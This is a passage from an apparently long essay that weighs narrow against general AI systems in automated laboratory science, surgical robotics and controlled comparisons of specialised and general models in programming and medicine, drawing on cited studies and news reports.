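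In one test, Kosmos received measurements of chemicals from the brains of mice, some of which had been in a cold, torpor-like state. It reached the same main conclusion as the original researchers, whose work was unpublished at the time: the cold brains seemed to be recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were making new ones instead, but the data showed only the amount of each chemical at one moment. Settling the matter would have required an experiment that tracked the chemicals over time, which a biologist could have run but Kosmos could not, because it can only analyse the data it receives.

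### Robots and the A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab is an automated laboratory in Berkeley where robots mix powders, heat them, and examine the products with X-rays. In 2023 it tried to make 57 materials that people had specified, and its team reported success with 36, or 63%, according to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*. The result attracted a lot of attention because the team presented most of the materials as new.

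A group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reviewed the results and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that its automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable and that the predictions it relied on did not account for disorder. If a material contains two metals, a prediction may assign each metal its own fixed positions in the crystal, while in the real material the two share those positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can give very similar X-ray patterns, and chemists often already knew the disordered one. The A-Lab could therefore make a known material and record it as new.

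The criticism damages the claim of discovery much more than the robotics, because the robots did mix and heat the powders. The mistake was in identifying the materials they produced. This is a typical risk for a narrow system, since software that looks for the best match to a predicted structure will usually find one, even when the right structure is missing from its list.

Newer laboratories let groups of agents plan the work as well. Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports on a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that designs and runs DNA experiments from a typed request. It can operate more than 20 types of equipment, and people only restock the chemicals and service the machines. In tests, it matched experts' yields in one method of making DNA, ran simultaneous procedures 3.2 times faster, stored digital data in DNA and recovered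 it exactly, and confirmed a known cancer mutation. People could define success in advance for all of these tests, so the results show skill at carrying out experiments more than at choosing them.

张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, describes a Google prototype that has to revise its own plans. The software keeps a digital copy of the laboratory bench, including the position of the robot's arm and the liquid in each container, and checks every plan for collisions and other faults before the robot moves. In a search involving the protein myoglobin, the system found what looked like a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Researchers still review its plans and supervise the robot.

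Existing robots can also be given a broader controller. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot designed for drug discovery. The combined system now does research on brewer's yeast, including identifying questions and evaluating results.

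### One month, one reaction

The most complete example so far is probably a chemistry project that Google and Molecule.one carried out in October 2026. They combined Gemini 4 Argon, Google's leading general model, with Maria, Molecule.one's platform for drug chemistry, and a robotic laboratory. The system had to come up with its own research idea. People gave it only a broad brief to look for valuable new reagents and design a reaction that takes place in a single container.

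Within three days it had produced an idea and a detailed plan. It proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that a carbon–carbon bond would join two common building blocks of drugs. Chemists value such precise changes because they can then alter a molecule's core without rebuilding it from scratch.

Maria took half an hour to plan 384 experiments, which human chemists then adjusted. The robots ran them, but almost none removed the nitrogen. The chemists found that two ingredients used in nearly every experiment were reacting badly with each other. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* notes that neither the people nor the AI had foreseen this. One experiment without the problem had worked, so the team replaced one of the two ingredients. The reaction then succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts and, in a final round, in 6 of 7. By 1 November the companies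 had shown that it worked with a wide range of starting compounds.

This account comes from news reports of the companies' own preprint, and it includes the failures. The chemists also found that the AI had misreported some of the papers it cited. A new chemist might well make the same mistakes with ingredients and citations. The important difference is that the system didn't work out for itself why the first round had failed, which a productive chemist has to do regularly.

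The project also shows why experimental science offers so little feedback. It completed 487 automated runs in a month, but in only three rounds, so the system could change its plan only twice based on results. In the same time, Lean can check thousands of a prover's attempts.

The system did part of every step up to the analysis, which no earlier system in this section did in chemistry. It is still far from whole-field performance, because it completed only one project, with help, in a laboratory its owners had designed for one kind of chemistry. Gemini could presumably plan an experiment on polymers or battery materials, but the robots might not be able to run it. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, made a similar point about biology in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He said a robot would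 have to do the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that come naturally to a good student, and that robotics isn't close to this.

### Did Claude discover an enzyme system?

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its AI model Claude had made a discovery in biology. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. Biologists had earlier noticed an unusual repeating pattern in bacterial DNA that turned out to be part of a defence system, CRISPR. That system became the basis of modern gene editing, so another such pattern could be important.

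The scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA next to one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria.

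Biologists already knew of this enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein as parts of a larger system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and the results have not been peer reviewed.

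Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that his unpublished doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen described essentially the same thing. He had put drafts and analyses into his private Claude account. He told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He said information about it might have reached the model during training, but he thought it more plausible that Anthropic's search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports his claim that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

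If either of Mestre's explanations is right, the discovery is weaker evidence of what Claude can do by itself. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, Mestre seems to have found the system too, so the case is better evidence of Claude's speed than of an ability people lack. He had used Claude extensively in his own research, so a general model had some part in both versions of the discovery.

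Claude's most interesting contribution was deciding what to report. The instruction to find something interesting left that judgement to the agents. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called this a real change from asking a model to analyse a given dataset. He also said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge, and biologists have only begun that part.

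### Research that its judges rejected

All of these projects come from organisations that chose what to announce. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, designed a test that would also reveal failure. They gave each of the central questions from two unpublished papers to an AI agent and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The questions came from machine learning, which is not a hard science. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data.

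Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The engineering went better than predicted, since nine of eleven collaborators had expected before the test that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

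The papers were much worse. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the results were disappointing. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. Copies of the model acting as reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

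The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample, though another attempt at one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Stronger models have come out since and might do better.

The result is more worrying for laboratory science than its machine-learning subject suggests. The experiments ran on a computer, so the agents could have repeated a disappointing test on a larger scale within hours. In biology, repeating a test that way might take a month. The agents failed mainly at deciding whether a bad result came from a bad idea or a bad test, and faster robots would not help with that.

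### Which route does the combination support?

In most of these systems, a language model decides what to do and calls specialised software or instruments to do it. According to Anthropic, Biomni, a platform from Stanford University, gives a model access to hundreds of biomedical tools and databases. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models ran a design campaign with little human involvement, and that over 20% of their proteins attached to the intended targets. The rate varied from 90% for some targets to zero for others.

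*The new AI for science is different*, an essay by a climate scientist, argues that the two components differ in kind. A typical narrow system is a network trained on many examples to produce an answer directly, such as tomorrow's weather map. The essay calls this "artificial intuition" because it resembles a person guessing from experience. A language model can instead produce an algorithm, an equation or an explanation, which people can check and understand. For example, researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to find an exact solution to a simplified mathematical model of a magnet. The usual approach would have been to train a network to approximate the solution.

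The difference is real, but it isn't the same as the one between narrow and general systems. Meta-DENDRAL produced readable rules about how molecules break, and AlphaProof produces proofs, yet both are narrow. A language model can also answer from something like intuition. The essay acknowledges that some cases will be hard to separate. Combined systems are among them, because a language model can decide that the best method is to train a network.

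Gemini with Maria is a general reasoner by the test of breadth, because Gemini can still reason about earthquakes when it has no chemistry software to call. A chemist doesn't become a narrow thinker by using a spectrometer or looking up a structure that AlphaFold predicted, and Bensinger's description of scientific work includes running the equipment.

Without Maria and the robots, Gemini could have proposed the reaction but not made it work. Someone who shares Drexler's view would therefore be partly right to reply that the specialised parts supply most of the expertise and that the whole closely resembles his collection of services. But the forecasts differ on whether the part that makes the decisions has to be broad, and the usefulness of the other parts doesn't settle that.

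A better test would replace the language model with a planner limited to chemistry and keep everything else the same. If the system did as well, the result could be credited to narrow systems. Such a planner might complete AutoDNA's four tasks, which had clear goals from the start. It would have more trouble choosing a worthwhile reaction from a vague brief, although Gemini's choice did not obviously require knowledge from outside chemistry. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a whole research project.

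For now, the evidence supports the direction of Bensinger's forecast, because the systems that have come closest to doing a whole project use a general reasoner to direct narrow tools. The support is strongest where the general model makes the difficult decisions, and weak where it only passes a request to the right tool. The evidence doesn't show that a narrow system couldn't make those decisions. General systems may have come first partly because developers already had strong general models and little reason to build a chemistry-only planner.

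## Surgery: from fixed procedures to open-heart operations

A failed reaction in a robotic laboratory wastes some time and ingredients, but a surgical robot's mistake can injure a patient. The surgical robot therefore has to be far more reliable, and its developers can't train it by trial and error on patients. It also needs physical skill, since a system could answer every question in a surgical textbook and still be unable to place a stitch.

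### Who controls the robot

Surgeons control most surgical robots. With the da Vinci system, a surgeon sits at a console and moves controls, and the robot's instruments copy the movements inside the patient. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of da Vinci procedures in 2025 at about 3.15 million.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, examined 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They sorted the robots by how much each one decides and does without the surgeon.

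| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Works under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Plans a procedure for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs whole procedures with minimal human help | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates with no human involved | 0 |

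These levels measure only independence, so a robot that removed gallbladders without any help, and could do nothing else, would be highly autonomous but very narrow. A robot can also be broad without being autonomous. Outlook Business' *Who Is 'Surgie'?* describes a humanoid robot from the University of California San Diego that can hold standard surgical instruments and, in a study published in July 2026, helped to remove a gallbladder from a large animal. A surgeon controlled every movement remotely, though some descriptions called the robot AI-powered.

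### Procedures that can be mapped beforehand

Machines already perform parts of some operations on patients. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon chooses the settings and fixes the eye in place. One laser then cuts a thin flap in the cornea and another reshapes the tissue underneath, both following a programmed sequence. In some knee and hip replacements, software uses a scan to plan the shape of the cavity for the implant. The surgeon checks the plan and matches it to the patient's actual bone, and the robot mills the cavity while the surgeon watches. In radiosurgery, clinicians similarly approve a plan, and a machine then delivers radiation to destroy a target in the brain.

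*Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, places laser eye surgery and bone milling at Level 4, but Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at Level 3. The sources agree on what the machines do but disagree on how much weight to give the surgeon's approval of the plan.

These procedures suit machines because the target keeps its shape. Bone is rigid, so a plan made from the previous day's scan is still accurate while the robot cuts. Bowel moves on its own and changes shape when an instrument touches it. Narrow systems therefore reached surgery first, often without machine learning, but on tasks that people had already made uniform.

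### STAR: stitching intestine in live pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, extended planned surgery to soft tissue. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues reported in 2022 that it had sewn together the cut ends of intestine in live pigs by keyhole surgery. Surgeons have to make this kind of join after removing a piece of bowel. The stitches must be evenly spaced and take in enough tissue, or the join may leak.

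STAR relied on markers on the bowel that glow in near-infrared light. Its endoscope, the camera that goes inside the body, tracked them with a near-infrared detector and also captured three-dimensional images. The software used this information to plan the stitches on the curved surface. According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a human had to approve the plan before the robot carried it out independently. STAR's builders had written the sequence of actions by hand.

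The experiment involved four pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that STAR was more consistent than expert surgeons in needle placement, stitch spacing, and the amount of tissue each stitch took in. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt in live animals, so it had to repeat about a third of them. Four animals are too few to show whether more regular stitches lead to fewer leaks.

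### SRT-H: instructions in words

Krieger's laboratory built a later system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), very differently. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) trained it to imitate recordings of people operating a da Vinci robot, without programming its movements or putting markers on the tissue.

They chose one stage of gallbladder removal. Two tubes, a duct and an artery, connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on the left tube, cuts between them, and does the same to the right tube. The stage has 17 tasks, counting the return to a starting position after each clip or cut.

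SRT-H divides the work between two networks. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains the cycle:

1. Every three seconds, the upper network looks at the five latest endoscope images. It produces the next task in words, such as "place second clip on left tube".
2. It also decides whether something has gone wrong. If so, it chooses one of 18 kinds of correction, such as moving the right arm to the right.
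3. The lower network receives either the task or the correction, but not both, along with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments.
4. It produces about two seconds of movement, and the cycle continues.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which contain over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, totaling about 20 hours. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident recorded each task many times on the same organ. They used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before the blades closed, so the tissue stayed intact for the next attempt. They also deliberately started some demonstrations with an instrument in the wrong place and then corrected it, so the networks learned what mistakes look like and how to recover from them.

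In the final test, SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before. Videos on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), show it correcting itself, including one in which the clip applier closes in on both tubes and the upper network directs it back to one. The robot also coped when the researchers changed its starting position and added dye that looked like blood, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

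People had made the task easier in several ways. The gallbladders came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Before recording the training data, people cut away the tissue that hides the two tubes. They also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. During the tests, the robot paused for someone to load new clips and change its tools.

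Eight successes in eight attempts are also weaker evidence than a 100% success rate suggests. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of eight successes in a row is *p*^8. That chance is 5% when

*p* = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

so the test rules out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, only success rates below about 69%. To show in the same way that a robot succeeds at least 98% of the time, its developers would need 149 successes without a failure.

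### Live animals in 2026

Yee and colleagues, most of them at Seoul National University and its hospital, tested a learned system on live rabbits. They collected training data by attaching sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments during rabbit appendix removals, rather than by recording a robot. They obtained 849 usable demonstrations from four rabbits, totaling just over two hours. They trained a network on these demonstrations, then had it control two robot arms in four other rabbits, with an instrument that cuts using electric current.

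The robot removed the appendix in three of the four animals. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped it before the network could act, and people finished by hand. All four were alive and apparently healthy a week later. With so few animals, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 25%.

The network was in control for 15 to 34 seconds per animal. A surgeon positioned the instruments, supervised, and pressed a key when each stage began. The researchers had trained a second network to recognise the stages from video, but on endoscope images in the live tests it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In SRT-H, the equivalent network chose the right task 97% of the time, under laboratory conditions much like those in its training data. Changes in the images therefore seem to disrupt recognition of the stages more easily than the movements themselves.

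*Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that assists a surgeon. The surgeon points to a piece of bowel with an instrument. The robot grasps it, waits for the surgeon to take hold of the other end, then pulls until the bowel is straight and keeps it under tension. After training only on a plastic model, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on bowel from dead pigs. The team also ran it in live pigs but has published only preliminary results, without a success rate.

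All these learned systems worked on animals, organs or models. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review of chest cancer surgery, reports no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

### What an open-heart operation adds

In many open-heart operations, the surgeon cuts through the breastbone and connects the patient to a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. The team stops the heart, the surgeon repairs a valve or sews on a new vessel, and the team restarts the heart. A stopped heart stays fairly still, so the stitching may not be much harder to automate than STAR's. Most of the extra difficulty comes from everything else the surgeon has to manage.

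Blood hides what the surgeon is looking at, and heavy bleeding leaves little time to find the source. The dye in the SRT-H test changed the colour of the tissue, but it did not keep flowing or put an animal's life at risk. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their surgical robot model, discussed below, can't detect or respond to torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves.

Patients' bodies also differ. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares autonomous surgery to autonomous driving, with the instrument as the car and anatomy as the road, and attributes most of the delay to anatomy. Different organs can have similar textures, and tissue deforms and shifts with breathing. In the chest, the largest blood vessels are close by. A hospital can't exclude the 10% of patients with difficult anatomy, as SRT-H's developers could exclude organs.

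The surgeon works with an anaesthetist, nurses, assistants and the person who runs the heart-lung machine. Each notices things the others need to know about, such as a fall in blood pressure or a missing clip. Mazza's robot responds to one gesture from one colleague, which is useful but a very small part of teamwork.

Rare emergencies may be the hardest cases for a system that learns only from examples. Suppose one kind of emergency happens in one operation in 1,000, and a developer has recordings of 500 operations. The chance that the recordings contain no example of it is 0.999^500, or about 61%. But if there are 100 such kinds, occurring independently, about one operation in ten will involve at least one of them. A surgeon who meets an unfamiliar emergency can reason from anatomy, from other operations, and from what the anaesthetist reports. This is the best argument for expecting a general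 reasoner to perform open-heart surgery first, since Bensinger's example requires a high success rate in an ordinary, messy operating room.

### Two hundred steps

Suppose that an operation has 200 steps, that all of them must succeed, and that failures are independent. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole operation succeeds with probability

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

so almost one patient in five suffers a failure. For the whole operation to succeed 98% of the time, each step has to succeed 99.99% of the time.

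Recovery from errors changes this a great deal. Let *q* be the chance that a step goes wrong and *r* the share of errors that the robot notices and repairs. The operation then succeeds with probability

(1 − *q*(1 − *r*))^200

| Success of each step at first attempt | No errors repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |

A robot that errs in one step out of a hundred but repairs 99% of its errors is therefore as reliable as one that errs in one step out of ten thousand and can't repair any. This is why SRT-H's recovery demonstrations matter, and why STAR could finish its work although so many stitches needed another attempt. Repeated attempts also make up for poor judgement. SRT-H chose the right kind of correction only 70% of the time, but if each choice were independent, three attempts would include at least one right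 choice 97% of the time.

However, some errors can't be undone. A robot can move a badly placed clip applier but can't reverse a cut through the wrong artery. If one error in 20 is irreversible, *r* can't exceed 95%, and a robot with 99% success per step can't do better than about 90% overall. To reach 98%, it would have to make fewer errors or avoid the irreversible ones, for example by checking again before every cut.

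Real failures are not independent either. A patient with fragile tissue is at greater risk at every stitch, so failures tend to cluster in the same patients. The average success rate would then be higher than the formula gives, but difficult patients would do much worse.

### One procedure or many robots

SRT-H and the rabbit system each learned one procedure. The alternative is to train a model on many robots and tasks and then adapt it to surgery. Such models usually turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements, so researchers call them vision-language-action models. Many build on networks already trained on text and pictures.

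Outside surgery, training on data from many kinds of robot has worked well. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled over a million recordings from different kinds of robot. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RT-2-X, a model trained on the pooled data, improved the success rate on new kinds of task by about 50% over RT-2, which had learned from a single kind of robot. Later models adapted to new robots with little extra training.

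The benefit did not carry over to surgery at first. On SutureBot, a test of stitching on a silicone pad, several leading general models did much worse than a small network trained only on about six hours of stitching. Nelson and colleagues attributed this to the large difference between everyday tasks and surgery. Household robots mostly handle rigid objects and can usually try again, whereas surgical robots handle soft tissue and may do permanent harm.

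They therefore built a surgical dataset modeled on *Open X-Embodiment*. More than 50 institutions contributed 780 hours of recordings from 20 kinds of robot. The largest earlier public collection from a surgical robot had about 20 hours. The researchers, some of them from the chip company NVIDIA, used the data to train GR00T-H, a surgical version of NVIDIA's general robot model GR00T-N1.6.

Three comparisons from 2026 give conflicting results:

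| Test | Specialised network | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete suture on silicone (Nelson and colleagues) | 0 of 20 | GR00T-H 5 of 20, GR00T-N1.6 0 of 20 |
| Grasping and pulling model bowel (Mazza and colleagues) | 17 of 20 | π0.5 0 of 20, SmolVLA 0 of 20 |
| Reaching and gripping a simulated rabbit appendix (Yee and colleagues) | 13 of 16 | GR00T-H 0 of 16 |

In every test, the testers' own system won, and researchers tend to put more effort into making their own system work. Mazza and colleagues also gave the general models a row of zeros in place of the robot arm's position, which may have hurt their performance. In Nelson's test, the specialised network did worse than in earlier published results, after instruments had worn and cameras had been replaced. GR00T-H handled those changes better, which is an advantage in a hospital.

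The amount of surgical data seems to explain part of the disagreement. π0.5 has about 4 billion adjustable connections, compared with 53 million in Mazza's network, but it had only 120 demonstrations from which to adapt to the task. Surgical training helped GR00T-H learn more from the same recordings than GR00T-N1.6 did. After training on two hours of stitching demonstrations, GR00T-H matched the specialised network on the separate parts of the task, at about 47%, while GR00T-N1.6 scored about 20%. After six hours, GR00T-H scored 73%, the specialised network 50% and GR00T-N1.6 37%. GR00T-H also outperformed GR00T-N1.6 on three different surgical robots, which is the best evidence so far that training transfers between them.

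That explanation does not account for GR00T-H's failure on the simulated appendix, where it had surgical training and 533 demonstrations. Transfer can fail even between similar tasks. Yee and colleagues found that training their network on dead rabbits improved its predictions for live ones when they used few recordings of live animals, but not when they used half or more of those recordings.

Broad training did help their specialised network in another way. Replacing its vision component with DINOv3, a network trained on a very large and varied collection of images, cut dangerous pushing against the body wall from 88% of simulated attempts to 6%. A vision network trained on surgical images gave no further benefit. SRT-H also used components trained on general images and text. These systems are narrow because each can do only one procedure, but their makers built them with broadly trained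 components.

GR00T-H is broad for a surgical robot, but it is not a general reasoner in the sense of Bensinger's forecast. Nothing suggests that it can reason about chemistry or even about an unexpected fall in blood pressure. A more general system might combine a language model with a skilled lower network. SRT-H's networks already pass instructions in words, so a language model trained on descriptions of rare emergencies could in principle replace the upper one. It would have to interpret live images correctly within seconds, and written descriptions of torn arteries would not prepare it well to find one in a pool of blood.

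No approach is close to the reliability that an operation with many steps requires. GR00T-H averaged a 64% success rate on the 29 separate steps of a suture in pork belly, and only 20–30% on the cutting steps. If each of the 29 steps succeeded 64% of the time and the system could not recover from a failure, it would complete the whole sequence about twice in a million attempts.

### Scarce data and regulation

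Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but surgery leaves few records that can train a robot. Hospitals have many videos of operations, but training a robot also requires data on how the instruments moved, and nobody normally records that for hand-held instruments. *Cosmos-H-Surgical* (2025) says collecting video matched with movement data is prohibitively expensive because of patient safety, regulation and limited access to operating rooms.

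Researchers are trying to avoid the problem by working out the movements from video alone, as in *SurgVIL* (2026). Yee and colleagues report position errors of 6–12 millimetres for such methods. Their own sensors measured an instrument's depth to within about 1.4 millimetres, and in simulation an error of 2.7 millimetres prevented most successful lifts of the appendix. If video-based methods become accurate enough, broad models should gain the most, because they could learn from recordings of every kind of operation.

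Regulation slows both routes. Most of the robots that Lee and colleagues examined reached the US market because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, and only 19 of the 49 had data from clinical testing. A robot at Level 4 or 5 would have no obvious equivalent. Lee and colleagues expect the FDA may require its strictest form of approval, which takes longer and costs more. They also mention a concern that such a robot would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not normally regulate.

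The need for evidence could still favour narrow systems. A company with a robot for one operation might have to show 149 successes in a row to support a claim of 98% reliability. A company with a general model for 50 operations would need 7,450 successes if regulators wanted the same evidence for each operation and didn't count success at one as evidence about another. A narrow robot could therefore reach patients first even if a general one were easier to build.

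## Controlled comparisons of narrow and broad training

Comparing a protein predictor with a chatbot gives weak evidence about the effect of breadth, because their developers have different data, budgets and aims. A better experiment would train one system on a single field and another on many, keep everything else equal, and give both the same test. Researchers have come closest to this in programming and medicine, where they can compare a specialised model with the general model it was made from or with the general model's successor.

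### A specialised system and its successor at a programming olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics is a yearly programming contest for school pupils. In 2024 contestants had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. OpenAI entered a specialised system called o1-ioi, which it describes in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The company started from o1, its first reasoning model, and gave it more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. Its engineers then wrote a strategy for choosing what to submit:

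1. Divide each problem into the parts that earn points, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each part.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run every program on them, and group the programs that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups, using a learned score and the number of tests that their programs fail.
4. Submit programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest part of the problem.

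The system scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the same system scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, so it had evidently written much better programs than the strategy could pick out.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without any of this machinery. o3 generated about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. These scored 396. o3 often checked a fast program by writing a slower, simpler one and comparing their outputs. It learned to do this in training, without anyone programming the check.

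| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | Olympiad score, 50 submissions per problem | Olympiad score, 10,000 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1,673 | – | – |
| o1-ioi (specialised) | 2,214 | 213 | 362 |
| o3 (later general model) | 2,724 | 396 | – |

On Codeforces, extra training on programming raised o1's rating by 134 points. Rejecting programs that failed the published examples added 285, and the rest of the strategy added 122. Three-quarters of the gain from specialisation therefore came from rules people wrote for selecting programs. Without those rules, o3 was rated 510 points higher than the specialised o1.

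This was not a matched experiment, because o3 was newer and had more reinforcement learning and fresher training data, although OpenAI checked that the data did not include the olympiad problems. The specialised system may also have kept most of o1's breadth, in which case it was never narrow, judged by its performance in other fields. The result shows that a better general model can make a hand-written strategy unnecessary, but not that broad training beats narrow training at equal cost.

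Strategies of this kind still help weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. They too generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups.

### Medically tuned models and their originals

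Researchers have compared specialised and general models for longer in medicine, where licensing exams provide ready-made questions. In 2023 the best-known specialised model was Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medical questions. That year GPT-4, with no medical tuning, scored 86.1% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports this score and a human expert baseline of 87%.

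The Medprompt method then improved GPT-4's answers without changing the model. It gave GPT-4 worked examples similar to each new question, had it write out its reasoning, and combined its answers from several attempts with the options in different orders. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a general model with Medprompt could match or outperform models specially tuned for medicine on standard tests.

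GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 came from different companies and base models, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of tuning. Comparing a tuned model with its own base model is fairer. Jeong and colleagues examined medical tuning in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) and concluded that its effect was limited.

Newer tuned models have done better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, a weighted average of how often each model beat the others. Three pairs show the range of results on questions with checkable answers. Most of the names include the model's size in billions of adjustable connections.

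| Original model | Medically tuned version | Original's win rate | Tuned version's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan M3 235B | 60.3% | 59.8% |

Tuning helped the two smaller models and made almost no difference to the largest. General models held the top seven places, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 66.3%. On open-ended questions, however, Baichuan M3 scored 56.8%, compared with 51.6% for the model it was tuned from. It ranked third on these questions, behind two OpenAI models but ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

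*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found a similar effect of size. MedGemma 4B diagnosed patients better than Gemma 3 4B in most specialties. In models with 27 billion connections, medical tuning helped in some specialties but gave no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. Larger models may already have learned much of what the tuning would teach them.

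Medical tuning seems to improve recall more than reasoning, so a general model with access to good sources can make up much of the difference. *MedMeta* (2026) had MedGemma and Gemma write the conclusions of reviews that combine many medical studies. When the models had to rely on memory, automated judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher. When both models received the source documents, neither the judges nor human experts found a significant difference. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) also gave models the full article they had to assess, and found a significant difference in only one of the pairs of models it tested.

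Tuning can also make a model worse. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically tuned version of Llama, Meta's open model, understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. The tuning had made the model rely too heavily on a few components that respond to jargon, without reorganising what it knew.

Newer general models often outperform medically tuned ones, even when the tuning helped. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that medical tuning improved two small models by about 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average score in the comparison. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), which aims to use only cases that models can't have seen in training, proprietary general models ranked first, open general models second and specialised medical models last.

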